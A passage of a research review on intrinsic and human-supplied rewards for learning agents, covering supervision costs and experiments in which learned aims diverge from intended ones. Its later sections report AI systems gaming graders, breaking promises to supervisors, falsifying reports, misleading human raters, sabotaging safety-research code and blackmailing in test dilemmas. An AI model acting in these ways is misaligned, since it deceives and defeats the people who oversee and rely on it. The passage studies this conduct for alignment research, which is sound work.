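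Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RetroAgent*, work with longer tasks, such as buying a product that fits a description on a simulated shopping site. An agent that finds the right product but fails to buy it gets no more task reward than one that never finds it. RetroAgent has the model look back over each attempt and estimate how much of the task it completed, as a number $\phi$ between 0 and 1. It then adds

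$$r_{\text{int}} = \max(0,\; \phi - \Phi)$$

to the task reward, where $\Phi$ is the highest average success rate so far on that task. If the agent has succeeded in at most 25% of attempts and rates a failed one at 0.6, the bonus is 0.35. Once it succeeds in 75% of attempts, the same partial progress earns nothing.

Because $\Phi$ comes from real results, self-assessment loses influence as the agent improves. This protection against inflated self-assessment is weak at the start, when $\Phi$ is 0 and an agent that gave itself full marks for every failure would receive the largest possible bonus. The better version of RetroAgent also trains the model's judgement against the actual outcome. Using a 7B Qwen model, that version succeeded in 82.3% of shopping tasks, compared with 66.9% for GRPO, and in 38.3% of attempts at the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, compared with 11.2% for GRPO. The agent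 also stores and consults written lessons from past attempts, so these gains are not due to the numerical bonus alone.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, are more careful about when to trust self-assessment. Their agent comments on its progress before every action, and each comment adds 0.1, 0 or −0.1 to its reward. Success is worth only 1, so an agent could collect more than that by praising itself fifteen times. The comments therefore don't count for the first 40 training steps. Their weight reaches its full value by step 50 and falls back to zero between steps 70 and 80. Wang and colleagues withdraw the bonus because it lacks the form that Ng and colleagues proved safe for shaping rewards, and keeping it would pull the final policy away from the real task.

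On simulated household tasks, the 4B model succeeded 96.9% of the time, compared with 86.7% for GRPO. A version that wrote the comments but received no reward for them reached 91.4%, so nearly half of the improvement came from having the model assess its situation before acting.

### How much outside information is needed

These experiments suggest that lasting improvement requires information from outside the model, whether from people, documents or automatic checks. Training on confidence alone seems mostly to make the model's likely answers even more likely. The best evidence comes from direct comparisons, in which models trained on answer keys or unit tests kept their gains while otherwise similar models trained on confidence lost theirs. The evidence from the mixed methods is weaker because their runs were short. R-Few's Solver trained for 100 steps and ExTra for 250, and majority voting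 at its most stable lasted about 1,000.

Some results don't fully fit this conclusion. He and colleagues report that TTRL raised a 7B model's accuracy to 68.1% on a small set of competition problems, while the original model's majority vote over 1,024 attempts was right on only 50.8%. If training had just made the model certain of its original majority answers, it would have scored at most 50.8%. Some of those majorities must therefore have changed, contrary to an assumption of the sharpening theorem. The theorem treats each problem separately, but a network uses the same parameters for all of them, so what it learns on one problem can correct its answer to another. Sharpening can therefore bring out more ability than a model's initial answers suggest, at least on a small dataset.

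Absolute Zero, designed by Andrew Zhao and colleagues in 2025, runs code to check whether an answer is right, which is about as reliable as a check can be. It still averaged about a point less than R-Zero, which has no outside check, on the nine tests of mathematics and general knowledge. Absolute Zero trains only on programming tasks, and an accurate check on those may improve performance in other subjects less than a doubtful vote on questions closer to those subjects.

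The closest thing to a counterexample is an experiment by He and colleagues with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model wrote a solution, then responded to a separate prompt by checking whether the solution used each number once and hit the target. Its verdict was the reward. For a while the model exploited its own checking, and around step 200 its verdicts became less accurate. Their accuracy then recovered, and the true success rate kept rising. The success rate of a 1.7B model that had been trained to follow instructions rose from just over 60% to more than 80%.

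No person, program or document judged those solutions. He and colleagues nevertheless class the reward as external because checking a sum is easier than finding one. Under the definition used for curiosity and confidence, the reward is closer to intrinsic, since the model itself judged the solutions. The puzzle and the checking prompt did supply a rule for success from outside. A clear criterion like this can be enough, without outside judgement of each answer, if the model applies it more reliably than it can satisfy it. Leike and colleagues made the same assumption about human evaluators. How a person words the criterion can matter a great deal. A version of the model without instruction training learned with one of the two checking prompts and failed with the other.

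## Studies of the people who supervise, and what their time costs

People who supervise a learning agent do four kinds of work: they judge its behaviour, take control of it, watch in case it needs them, and build the task. Building the task includes collecting example images for a success classifier, recording demonstrations and putting objects back after each attempt. Someone also had to write the checking prompt in the Countdown experiment, and a count of judgements or takeovers would not include that work.

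The intervention rate measures only the time a person spends in control, so it can fall to zero while the person's other work stays the same or grows. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) notes that takeovers can become rarer while people spend more time labelling outcomes, auditing results and maintaining automatic checks.

### What each kind of work costs

A person judging one action a second would need about 2,800 hours, or 16 months of full-time work, to judge ten million steps. At four seconds each, the middle of the range that Christiano and colleagues reported, 3,000 preference comparisons would take three hours and 20 minutes.

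That pace applies to clips of a second or two. *ARM* (2026) timed five people labelling robot recordings. In an eight-hour shift, they finished 250 samples, about one every two minutes, when they labelled only whether the robot was making progress, making none or losing progress. They finished 100 when they had to mark where each subtask began and ended. At those speeds, 3,000 samples would take 12 shifts with the simpler labelling and 30 with the subtask labelling. An automatic version of the simpler labelling processed more than 400,000 samples in eight hours.

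Much of the effort of comparing two attempts is the time spent watching them. Bıyık's *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* reports that robots learned almost twice as fast in elapsed time when people commented in words on a single attempt instead of comparing two. Comparisons are easier to give than demonstrations, but each one carries little information, so a robot may need many more of them.

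In most robot experiments, supervisors spend more time watching than steering. A person who is in control for 10% of a two-hour session steers for only 12 minutes but has to be there throughout. Halving the intervention rate saves six minutes of steering but doesn't reduce the time the person has to be present.

Shorter training sessions reduce the time a supervisor has to be present. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, trained a delivery robot and a four-legged robot with about seven minutes of supervision each, in sessions of at most 15 minutes. They trained the critic without a reward function, teaching it to assign a value of 1 to the person's actions and −1 to the robot's actions that the person overrode. In a corridor, the delivery robot then got past fixed obstacles in 85% of trials and past a walking person in 90%. The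 robots controlled only their speed and turning rate, which makes these tasks easier than inserting a plug. Someone also had to walk around in front of the robot while it trained.

*Zetta-RSR* (2026) gives unusually complete accounts for robot arms, using the formula

$$H = H_{\text{seed}} + n_{\text{sup}}\,T_{\text{real}}$$

where $H_{\text{seed}}$ is the time spent on the initial demonstrations, $n_{\text{sup}}$ is the number of supervisors and $T_{\text{real}}$ is the length of the session, including the quiet periods. Two operators worked four eight-hour days to record 600 demonstrations, so 64 person-hours produced 24 hours of recorded motion. The difference went on preparation, resets and breaks. Training runs used half of these demonstrations, which cost 32 person-hours, and one operator then supervised four robots for six or seven hours. Demonstrations therefore made up more than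 80% of the human time. Even this formula omits the work of developing the system.

### Training a program to do the watching

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried to replace the human supervisor with a classifier. They wanted an agent to learn a task without a single catastrophic mistake. Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose events to treat as catastrophes: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. A player can avert each at the last moment, so the supervisor needed no skill at the game.

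For about four hours, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the agent chose a catastrophic action, the researcher substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a classifier, called the Blocker, on these decisions, and it took over for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed. They set its threshold low, accepting that it would block some harmless actions.

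In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents with oversight learned to play well and caused no catastrophes, while agents without it caused more than 10,000 in each game. The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe by agents that weren't used to train it, including one that had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

The Blocker had to stay on permanently, because agents that received the penalty but faced no blocking never stopped causing catastrophes. Even after an agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and 0.3. Saunders and colleagues attribute the Pong result to catastrophic forgetting. Once an agent avoids a mistake, it stops collecting examples of it, and further training overwrites what it had learned.

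Deaths were harder to prevent in Road Runner. The final Blocker reduced them 50-fold, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, which is still far from zero. Dying at the right moment lets the player repeat part of the first level, where points are easy to get, so dying can raise the agent's score. With an earlier Blocker, the agent learned after 16 million frames to wait in the top right corner of the screen for its pursuer, the Coyote. That Blocker did not detect the danger, presumably because the position looked unlike its training images, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, and the retrained Blocker cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

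Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs per observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which multiply to a little under four and a half hours.

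The total was this low because the untrained agent kept trying the forbidden move. After 200,000 frames, it had learned to avoid the zone, and $\rho$ had risen to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that was already this careful, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of continuous watching. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the catastrophe would be walking off a ledge, agents of the time might have needed 100 million frames to find every room with a ledge. Saunders and colleagues estimated that watching this would take a year or more.

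A Blocker built on a modern pretrained vision model would probably need fewer than 120 examples. That would reduce $N_{\text{cat}}$, but a person would still wait as long for each example, and the wait grows as agents become more competent. One proposed remedy is an agent that explores aggressively at the start, so that it runs into most possible catastrophes while a person is still there to block them. An intrinsic reward for novelty could then save human labour directly, though Saunders and colleagues did not test this.

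### When people step in, and how well they steer

Methods that learn from takeovers rely on assumptions about why people take over and how good their corrections are. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) tested these assumptions in *Q-OIL*. Eight people with experience steering robots each supervised HIL-SERL on three simulated tasks. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 steps, and a person was in control for about 40,000 of them. For each task, the researchers also trained a reference agent, whose value function $V^*$ estimated how close the robot was to success at any moment.

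$V^*$ had usually levelled off or fallen over the steps before a takeover, although the robot's latest action was about as good as at other times, so people were reacting to a lack of progress. Deng and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion from their work on automatic rescues, that slow and unproductive exploration is a greater burden on supervisors than catastrophic failure.

This is awkward for a method such as RLIF, which penalises the step just before a takeover. People also need time to react, so *ValueFormer* (2026) treats the failure as starting 1.5 seconds before the takeover, or 15 movements for a robot that makes ten a second.

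Teegavarapu and colleagues turned the finding into a simple model, in which a person is more likely to intervene if $V^*$ has risen by less than some threshold over the last $k$ steps. On held-out data, the model caught 61% of the interventions, but only 17.5% of the moments it flagged were actual interventions, compared with 8% for moments flagged at random. Stalled progress is evidently part of why people step in, but most of their timing remains unexplained.

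The researchers measured steering quality by dividing the number of steps to the goal after a person's action by the number after the best action. The ratio averaged 1.91 for demonstrations and 3.16 for corrections. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal than at the start. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections.

These figures may underrate the participants. The learned value function used to calculate them could give too low a score to a person who grasps an object from the left when the reference agent prefers the right. Takeovers also tend to start from awkward positions, unlike demonstrations. But beginners would probably have done worse.

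Robots with more joints are even harder to correct. In *ROVE* (2026), taking over a humanoid robot requires two people. A supervisor decides when to step in, and an operator wears a motion-capture suit so that the robot follows their movements. Even skilled operators hesitate or pull their hands back while they adjust to the robot's pose. A policy trained to imitate the interventions did worse on both test tasks than the starting policy.

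Q-OIL therefore treats a correction as a hint about where to explore. It gives the robot a small bonus $b$ for each step under human control and uses two critics, which train towards the targets

$$Q_{\text{task}}:\; r + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s',a') \qquad\qquad Q_{\text{opt}}:\; r + b + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

where $b$ is zero when the robot is in control and $a'$ is the action the policy would take next. The policy learns to maximise $Q_{\text{opt}}$, with a weak additional pull towards the person's actions.

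The second critic is meant to stop the bonus from rewarding mistakes. Suppose $b$ is 0.1, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and a takeover lasts ten steps. With a single critic, the ten bonuses could add up to about 0.96 at the start of the takeover, and about 0.95 would carry back to the mistake that caused it. That is nearly as much as the reward for finishing the task, so the robot would learn to get stuck. With two critics, the target for the mistake comes from $Q_{\text{task}}$, which never includes a bonus. The ordinary reward for a successful rescue can still spread back to the mistake, which is the problem that PACT addresses. In simulation, success with two critics held steady for bonuses between 0.01 and 0.5, while success with one critic fell as the bonus grew.

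The researchers also trained a two-armed robot to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack. Q-OIL succeeded in 50% of attempts, with a person in control for 18.1% of the training steps. A method that combined reinforcement learning with imitation of the corrections never succeeded, with a person in control for 25.2% of the steps. On a pouring task, Q-OIL succeeded in 70% of attempts and the other method in 30%, but each method had only ten attempts.

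### Letting the robot ask for help

A person doesn't have to watch a robot constantly if the robot decides when it needs help. In *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, Xue, An and Yan counted watching as labour in a driving simulator. Methods in which the person decides when to intervene, such as RLIF, required attention for all 20,000 training steps. In agent-gated shared autonomy (AGSA), a separate agent requests help. The person says whether the request was justified, drives for a few steps and says whether that went better than the previous takeover. AGSA required attention for 7,900 steps, or 39.5% of the total.

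AGSA's cars reached their destination in 40% of tests, and RLIF's in 19%. On a five-point scale, participants rated the concentration they needed at 1.6 with AGSA and 4.7 with RLIF, and their anxiety at 2.0 and 4.3. Another method, which asked for help when it predicted a failure, needed human attention for only 47% of steps, but its cars never reached the destination.

Requests for help also interrupt whatever else the person is doing. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, define the burden on the supervisor as

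$$B = C\,(L + I)$$

where $C$ is the number of takeovers, $I$ is their average length in steps and $L$ is the time lost in switching. If $L$ is 10, then 20 takeovers of five steps have a burden of 300, while five takeovers of 20 steps have a burden of 150. The person steers for 100 steps in both cases, so the intervention rate is the same.

ThriftyDAgger calls in a human supervisor when a situation is novel or risky. It measures novelty by how much several copies of the policy, trained on different samples of the data, disagree about the next action. This resembles the curiosity reward based on ensemble disagreement, but here disagreement triggers a call to a person instead of rewarding the robot for seeking novelty. Risk is the estimated chance that the robot will fail from its current position. The supervisor sets a budget for interventions, such as 1% of steps, and the system adjusts its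 thresholds to match.

Ten people used this method and three earlier ones to supervise three simulated robots threading rings onto a peg. When using the methods that request help, they also played a card-matching game between requests. The table gives averages for sessions of 350 steps.

| Method | Takeovers | Steps steered | Pairs found | Robot successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger (person watches and decides) | 10.6 | 198 | No card game | 5.1 |
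| SafeDAgger (asks when it expects the person to act differently) | 22.1 | 234 | 17.7 | 3.0 |
| LazyDAgger (similar, with longer takeovers) | 10.0 | 220 | 20.9 | 5.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179 | 33.0 | 9.2 |

SafeDAgger interrupted people most often, and both the people and the robots did worst with it. With ThriftyDAgger, people found 58% more pairs than with LazyDAgger, and the robots succeeded 80% more often. Even so, a person was steering a robot for 179 of the 350 steps, about half of the session, although the intervention rate averaged over the three robots was only 17%.

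A robot can also ask for help when its progress stalls, the same cue that seems to prompt people to step in. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an arm that asks only then. It learned to pick up a cube in every test, with about half as many queries as an arm that asked constantly and did equally well. Without any help, the success rate was 61%.

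### One supervisor for many robots

A company with a hundred robots and ten supervisors has to decide which robots get help first. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, propose to judge such decisions by the return on human effort:

$$\text{ROHE} = \frac{M}{N}\cdot\frac{\text{total reward of all robots}}{1 + \text{total time spent helping}}$$

for $M$ people and $N$ robots. In their experiments the reward is the number of completed tasks, and they count time in hundreds of steps. If 100 robots complete 5,000 tasks and ten people spend 50,000 steps helping them, the return is about 1.

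The measure leaves out time spent waiting for a request. Also, if the company hired ten more supervisors who did nothing, $M$ would double and so would the return. The measure is therefore useful for comparing ways of allocating the same staff, which is how the researchers used it, but it is a poor guide to how many people to employ.

The study's best method sends supervisors first to robots that have fallen or got stuck, then to those whose policy is uncertain, then to those at risk of getting stuck. At the start of training it ignores stuck robots, because a weak policy would soon get stuck again and supervisors can use the time better by demonstrating. With 100 simulated robots, this method achieved up to 8.8 times the return of other methods. However, the ten supervisors were programs, and the calculation assumed that they understood every robot's situation perfectly and switched between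 robots instantly.

With four real robot arms and two people, the advantage was small. One likely reason is that people choose arbitrarily between equally good actions. This makes the policy uncertain about which action to copy, which triggers unnecessary requests for help.

Later systems reduce the need for supervisors by improving the robots as they work. *ARMADA* (2025) detects failures and lets people share control of several robots. Over two rounds of further training, its intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 points for an earlier method, although ARMADA's rate began higher. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) trains a shared policy on the experience of up to 96 robots without additional human corrections.

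### Paid work for AI laboratories

Developers of language models buy human judgements on a much larger scale, but they publish little about how many hours they pay for, so most figures come from suppliers and the press. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers who labelled toxic text for OpenAI through a contractor had taken home less than $2 an hour. In October 2025 Mercor, a company that recruits professionals such as lawyers, doctors and bankers to train AI models, said it was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, at an average of more than $85 an hour. That is roughly 17,600 hours of work a day from one supplier, or 2,200 eight-hour shifts.

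At $85 an hour, judging ten million steps one by one would cost about $236,000, and 3,000 preference comparisons about $280.

The work has been moving towards specialists. Business Insider reported in September 2025 that xAI had dismissed about 500 general annotators while planning to expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold. Spending on task building has also grown. That month, The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion over the following year on training environments, which are simulated workplaces with tasks for an agent and checks on the results.

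This suggests that paid labour has shifted to experts and task builders, with no sign that total spending has fallen. Total hours may still have fallen, since an hour of expert work costs more than 40 times what the Kenyan workers took home per hour. A high hourly rate makes sense when experts are building automatic checks. A task that takes an expert a full day to build costs about $700 at Mercor's average rate, and its check can then grade a million attempts.

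## Experiments in which learned aims depart from intended ones

An automatic check can grade a million attempts, but any mistake its author made applies to all of them. Even if the check is correct, the agent may learn a different aim that happens to earn the same reward. Two video game experiments show how these problems differ.

### A faulty reward and a correct one

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, most people think the aim is to finish the race quickly, but players score by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to maximize that score. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% more than human players.

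This is specification gaming, because the agent had learned exactly the behavior that its reward function rewarded. Anyone who glanced at the screen could have seen the problem. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented it, but did not test this. A similar fix worked in PEBBLE, where 200 comparisons got a simulated walker to use both legs.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a correctly specified reward. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 for reaching a coin and 0 for everything else. The training levels varied widely, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

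This would not have been clear from the success rate alone. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels. A script that only moved and jumped right got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lies in its path.

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation so as to exclude agents that merely blunder. The reward in the new situation must be low, and the behaviour $\tau$ must also satisfy

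$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

on average. The left side is the probability of that behaviour from an agent pursuing some reward, averaged over many possible rewards. The right side is its probability from a policy that isn't optimised for anything. Running smoothly to the wrong end of a level passes this test, whereas getting stuck on the first obstacle presumably would not.

Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more randomness helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in which coins appeared anywhere in the last fifth of each training level. The resulting agent could find coins anywhere in a level. A maze task required more variation. The agent learned to go to the top right corner instead of to a piece of cheese, and it kept relying partly on location until the cheese had appeared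 over quite a large region.

Sometimes even a person could not tell from the training data which goal was intended. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line and then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of the cases they counted. The training reward would have been the same whether the designer meant "fetch the line" or "fetch the yellow thing". In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents through more than 100 sequences of tasks, tested them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments, and found more broadly that conspicuous features drive what agents go on to pursue.

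An agent can also learn to pursue something that was useful only as a means to reward. In another maze, the agent used keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening them. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which delayed its reward for no benefit. This is the clearest case here of a learned drive that differs from the reward, which was external and correct throughout and included no bonus for keys.

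More frequent human feedback would not have helped the CoinRun agent. In the original training levels, a person who approved every good move would have approved moving right, and an operator waiting to take over would have had no reason to intervene. The agent needed levels where the coin was not at the right-hand end, and there an automatic reward was enough. Someone who checks only occasionally may well catch a boat going in circles, but even constant supervision can miss a wrong aim if the training situations never expose it.

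### Human judgement as a target for gaming

Agents trained on human feedback can also earn reward without doing the intended task, as in CoastRunners. OpenAI's 2017 presentation of the preference-comparison work by Christiano and colleagues described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The raters saw a flat image and approved. The researchers fixed this by adding thick lines to the scene that made depth easier to judge. More comparisons from the same raters, with the same view, would presumably have rewarded the trick more consistently.

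A reward model adds errors of its own, because it has to guess what people would say about behaviour they never saw. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI measured what happens when a language model is pushed hard against such guesses. Repeated human ratings would have cost too much, so a large reward model stood in for the human raters. Smaller reward models learned from its answers, and a language model then trained on the smaller models' scores. The reward from the stand-in first rose and then fell, while the score used for training went on rising. For reinforcement learning, the curve roughly followed

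$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

where $d$ measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.2. The true reward then peaks at about 1.5 when $d$ is 7.4, and all of the gain is gone by the time $d$ reaches 20.

Larger reward models, and more training data for them, delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Sparse human feedback may therefore not be enough to train a language model, although agents with simple simulated bodies have needed far fewer comparisons. Penalizing movement away from the initial policy had much the same effect as stopping training early.

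Models can mislead real raters as well. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models on human-style feedback and then asked people to judge the answers under a time limit. The models got better at convincing people but not at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on questions about long texts and by 18% on programming problems.

It would therefore be unfair to compare intrinsic rewards with a perfect human judge. A curious agent may get stuck in front of a noisy television, and a language model trained on its own confidence may end up certain of wrong answers, but agents trained on human approval have learned to look successful. I don't think these failures are equally bad, though: </br>

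human judgement at least depends on the goal, so its errors lie mostly where people can't see well, and better cameras or more time can reduce them. Prediction error is the same whether the hand holds the object or hides it.

### Learning to please the grader

An agent can exploit a reward without any notion of what a reward is. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) uses the boat example to distinguish reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what would score well and acts accordingly. A reward-seeker may behave perfectly, for instance by deciding not to fake a test result because a grader would probably notice. But it might fake the result if it expected no grader, or a careless one.

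Such a model is hard to tell from one that does what its developers intend, because both do the same thing whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model had learned about its grader. They trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts describing a grader that rewards one style of code and users who prefer the opposite style. A second copy learned the reverse. In a shorter account of the work, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, define the result as

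$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $f$ is a feature of the code, $G$ is the grader and $D$ is the other party. If the first copy uses $f$ in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the users would have a negative gap.

The opposing party is there because, in early trials with only one party, models that learned of that party's preference assumed that the others shared it. A model that adopted the grader's style might therefore have been trying to serve the user.

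Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four stages of one training run of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader, whether the documents set it against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. This increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the model's preference between them changed comparatively little.

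The next experiment tests honesty instead of code style. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but can finish the task only by using it. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

| Stage of o3 training | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
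| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it saw any documents. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made it mostly honest, but this is encouraging only while it expects that grader. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern.

The method also passed some checks on models whose tendencies the researchers already knew. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests. The average grader gap was 86 points for this version and 33 for the original. For a cheating version of Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15. The result for a model trained to please users was less convincing, because the model still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. The researchers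 attributed this to weak training of that model.

It is unclear how general the o3 result is. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same approach on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 may have had less reinforcement learning than o3, but nobody has shown that this explains the difference.

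### Why varied training might make it worse

Varying the coin's position during training corrected the CoinRun agent's behavior because running right no longer earned reward when the coin was elsewhere. Pleasing the grader, by definition, earns reward in every training environment, so varying the environments cannot rule out that aim.

More varied training may even make reward-seeking more likely to emerge, a hypothesis that *Physics of RL* supports with a mathematical toy model. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-workers at four organisations including OpenAI and Anthropic, presents a formal framework for how training changes a model's traits. The framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common.

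A model with a single choice is enough to see how variety could favour reward-seeking. Suppose it uses some strategy with probability $p$, and the strategy earns $r_1$ on average where the alternative earns $r_0$. If one adjustable number sets the log-odds of using the strategy, a small training step of size $\eta$ changes that number by

$$\eta\, p(1-p)(r_1 - r_0)$$

A strategy spreads if it earns more than the alternative, but slowly if the model rarely tries it. If training lasts 10,000 steps, split evenly across environments, a trick that works in only one environment gets 1,000 steps of practice when there are ten environments and only ten steps when there are 1,000. A strategy that works everywhere gets all 10,000 steps either way, so it can win even if it starts out much rarer. The toy model in *Physics of RL* has the same trade-off, so enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate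 however unlikely it is at the start.

The argument also applies to careful reasoning and to doing what the user asked, since both work across environments too. If every grader rewarded exactly what the developers intended, an honest model and a reward-seeker would earn the same, and the formula would favour neither. But if 5% of environments reward a cheat and penalise the honest solution, the reward-seeker, which works out what each grader rewards, earns more there and loses nothing elsewhere. The quality of the checks may therefore matter as much as the variety of the tasks, which is a problem for developers who want cheap checks on many tasks.

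### Remedies that carry over, and some that don't

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had trained. They gave the model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training that allowed such cheating. One trick was to end the test program early so that it reported success. When the researchers had the resulting model work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

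Ordinary training on human preferences in chat made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when acting as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked better. It still cheated, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%, probably because it no longer learned to associate cheating with bad behaviour in general. Højmark and colleagues regard this as a partial remedy, since later work found that it can still have unwanted effects.

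In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied which kinds of alignment training carry over to new situations. They compared several sets of training examples and tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing somebody for a crime.

| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
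| None added | – | 22% |
| Refusals in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals that also explain the model's values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice examples resembled the tests least, since the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to discuss it. Training on them matched the best result with about 1/28 as much text, and the model also did better on a separate, broader set of automated audits. Training directly on dilemmas like those in the tests raised the test scores but didn't improve the audit results by as much, so a developer who relied on it could lose a useful warning sign while most of the problem remained.

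The quality of the answers mattered a lot. Claude Sonnet 4 had rewritten each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without this rewriting, misbehaviour rose to 19%. In other experiments, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

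People wrote the principles and models wrote most of the examples, so a modest amount of human guidance had a large effect without a judgement on every step. But Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating. The wider problem also persists. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe newer models sabotaging code and assisting fraud in further tests.

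### The experiment nobody has run

None of these experiments tests a capable agent trained mainly on curiosity or a similar reward. The boat, the CoinRun agent and o3 all learned from external rewards. The Claude experiments started from models already trained on a vast amount of human text. The agents trained on curiosity in simulated games had no external reward, but they could not follow instructions or reason about their own training.

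*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes a self-described toy project that comes fairly close to this kind of experiment. A Qwen model with 2 billion parameters answered questions, mostly about itself, and then chose its own reward from 0 to 9 without any criteria. The 60 training runs used the same model and questions but produced models that behaved differently. Some claimed to have feelings, one kind praised the universe, and another said its own answers deserved full marks. With no outside standard, chance seems to have decided much of what the model became. But self-grading is different from novelty-seeking, and results from a model this small are weak evidence about capable ones.

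The o3 result may not carry over to an agent whose reward is its own prediction error either, because such an agent has no grader to please and might never learn to reason about one. It might instead learn to pursue surprises at the expense of what people ask for, or come to value something that coincided with surprises in training, much as the CoinRun agent came to value the right-hand side. Researchers could test this by adapting the method of Højmark and colleagues. They would teach two copies of the agent opposite things about which actions lead to novelty, then see whether the copies pursue novelty or do what the user asks.

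Highly capable agents are hard to train with intrinsic rewards. Training language models with confidence rewards has tended to collapse before the models become much more capable, and curiosity rewards have produced agents that are good at exploring games and mazes. Forecasts of what a far more capable curious agent would want therefore have to rely on argument and on analogies with agents trained in other ways.

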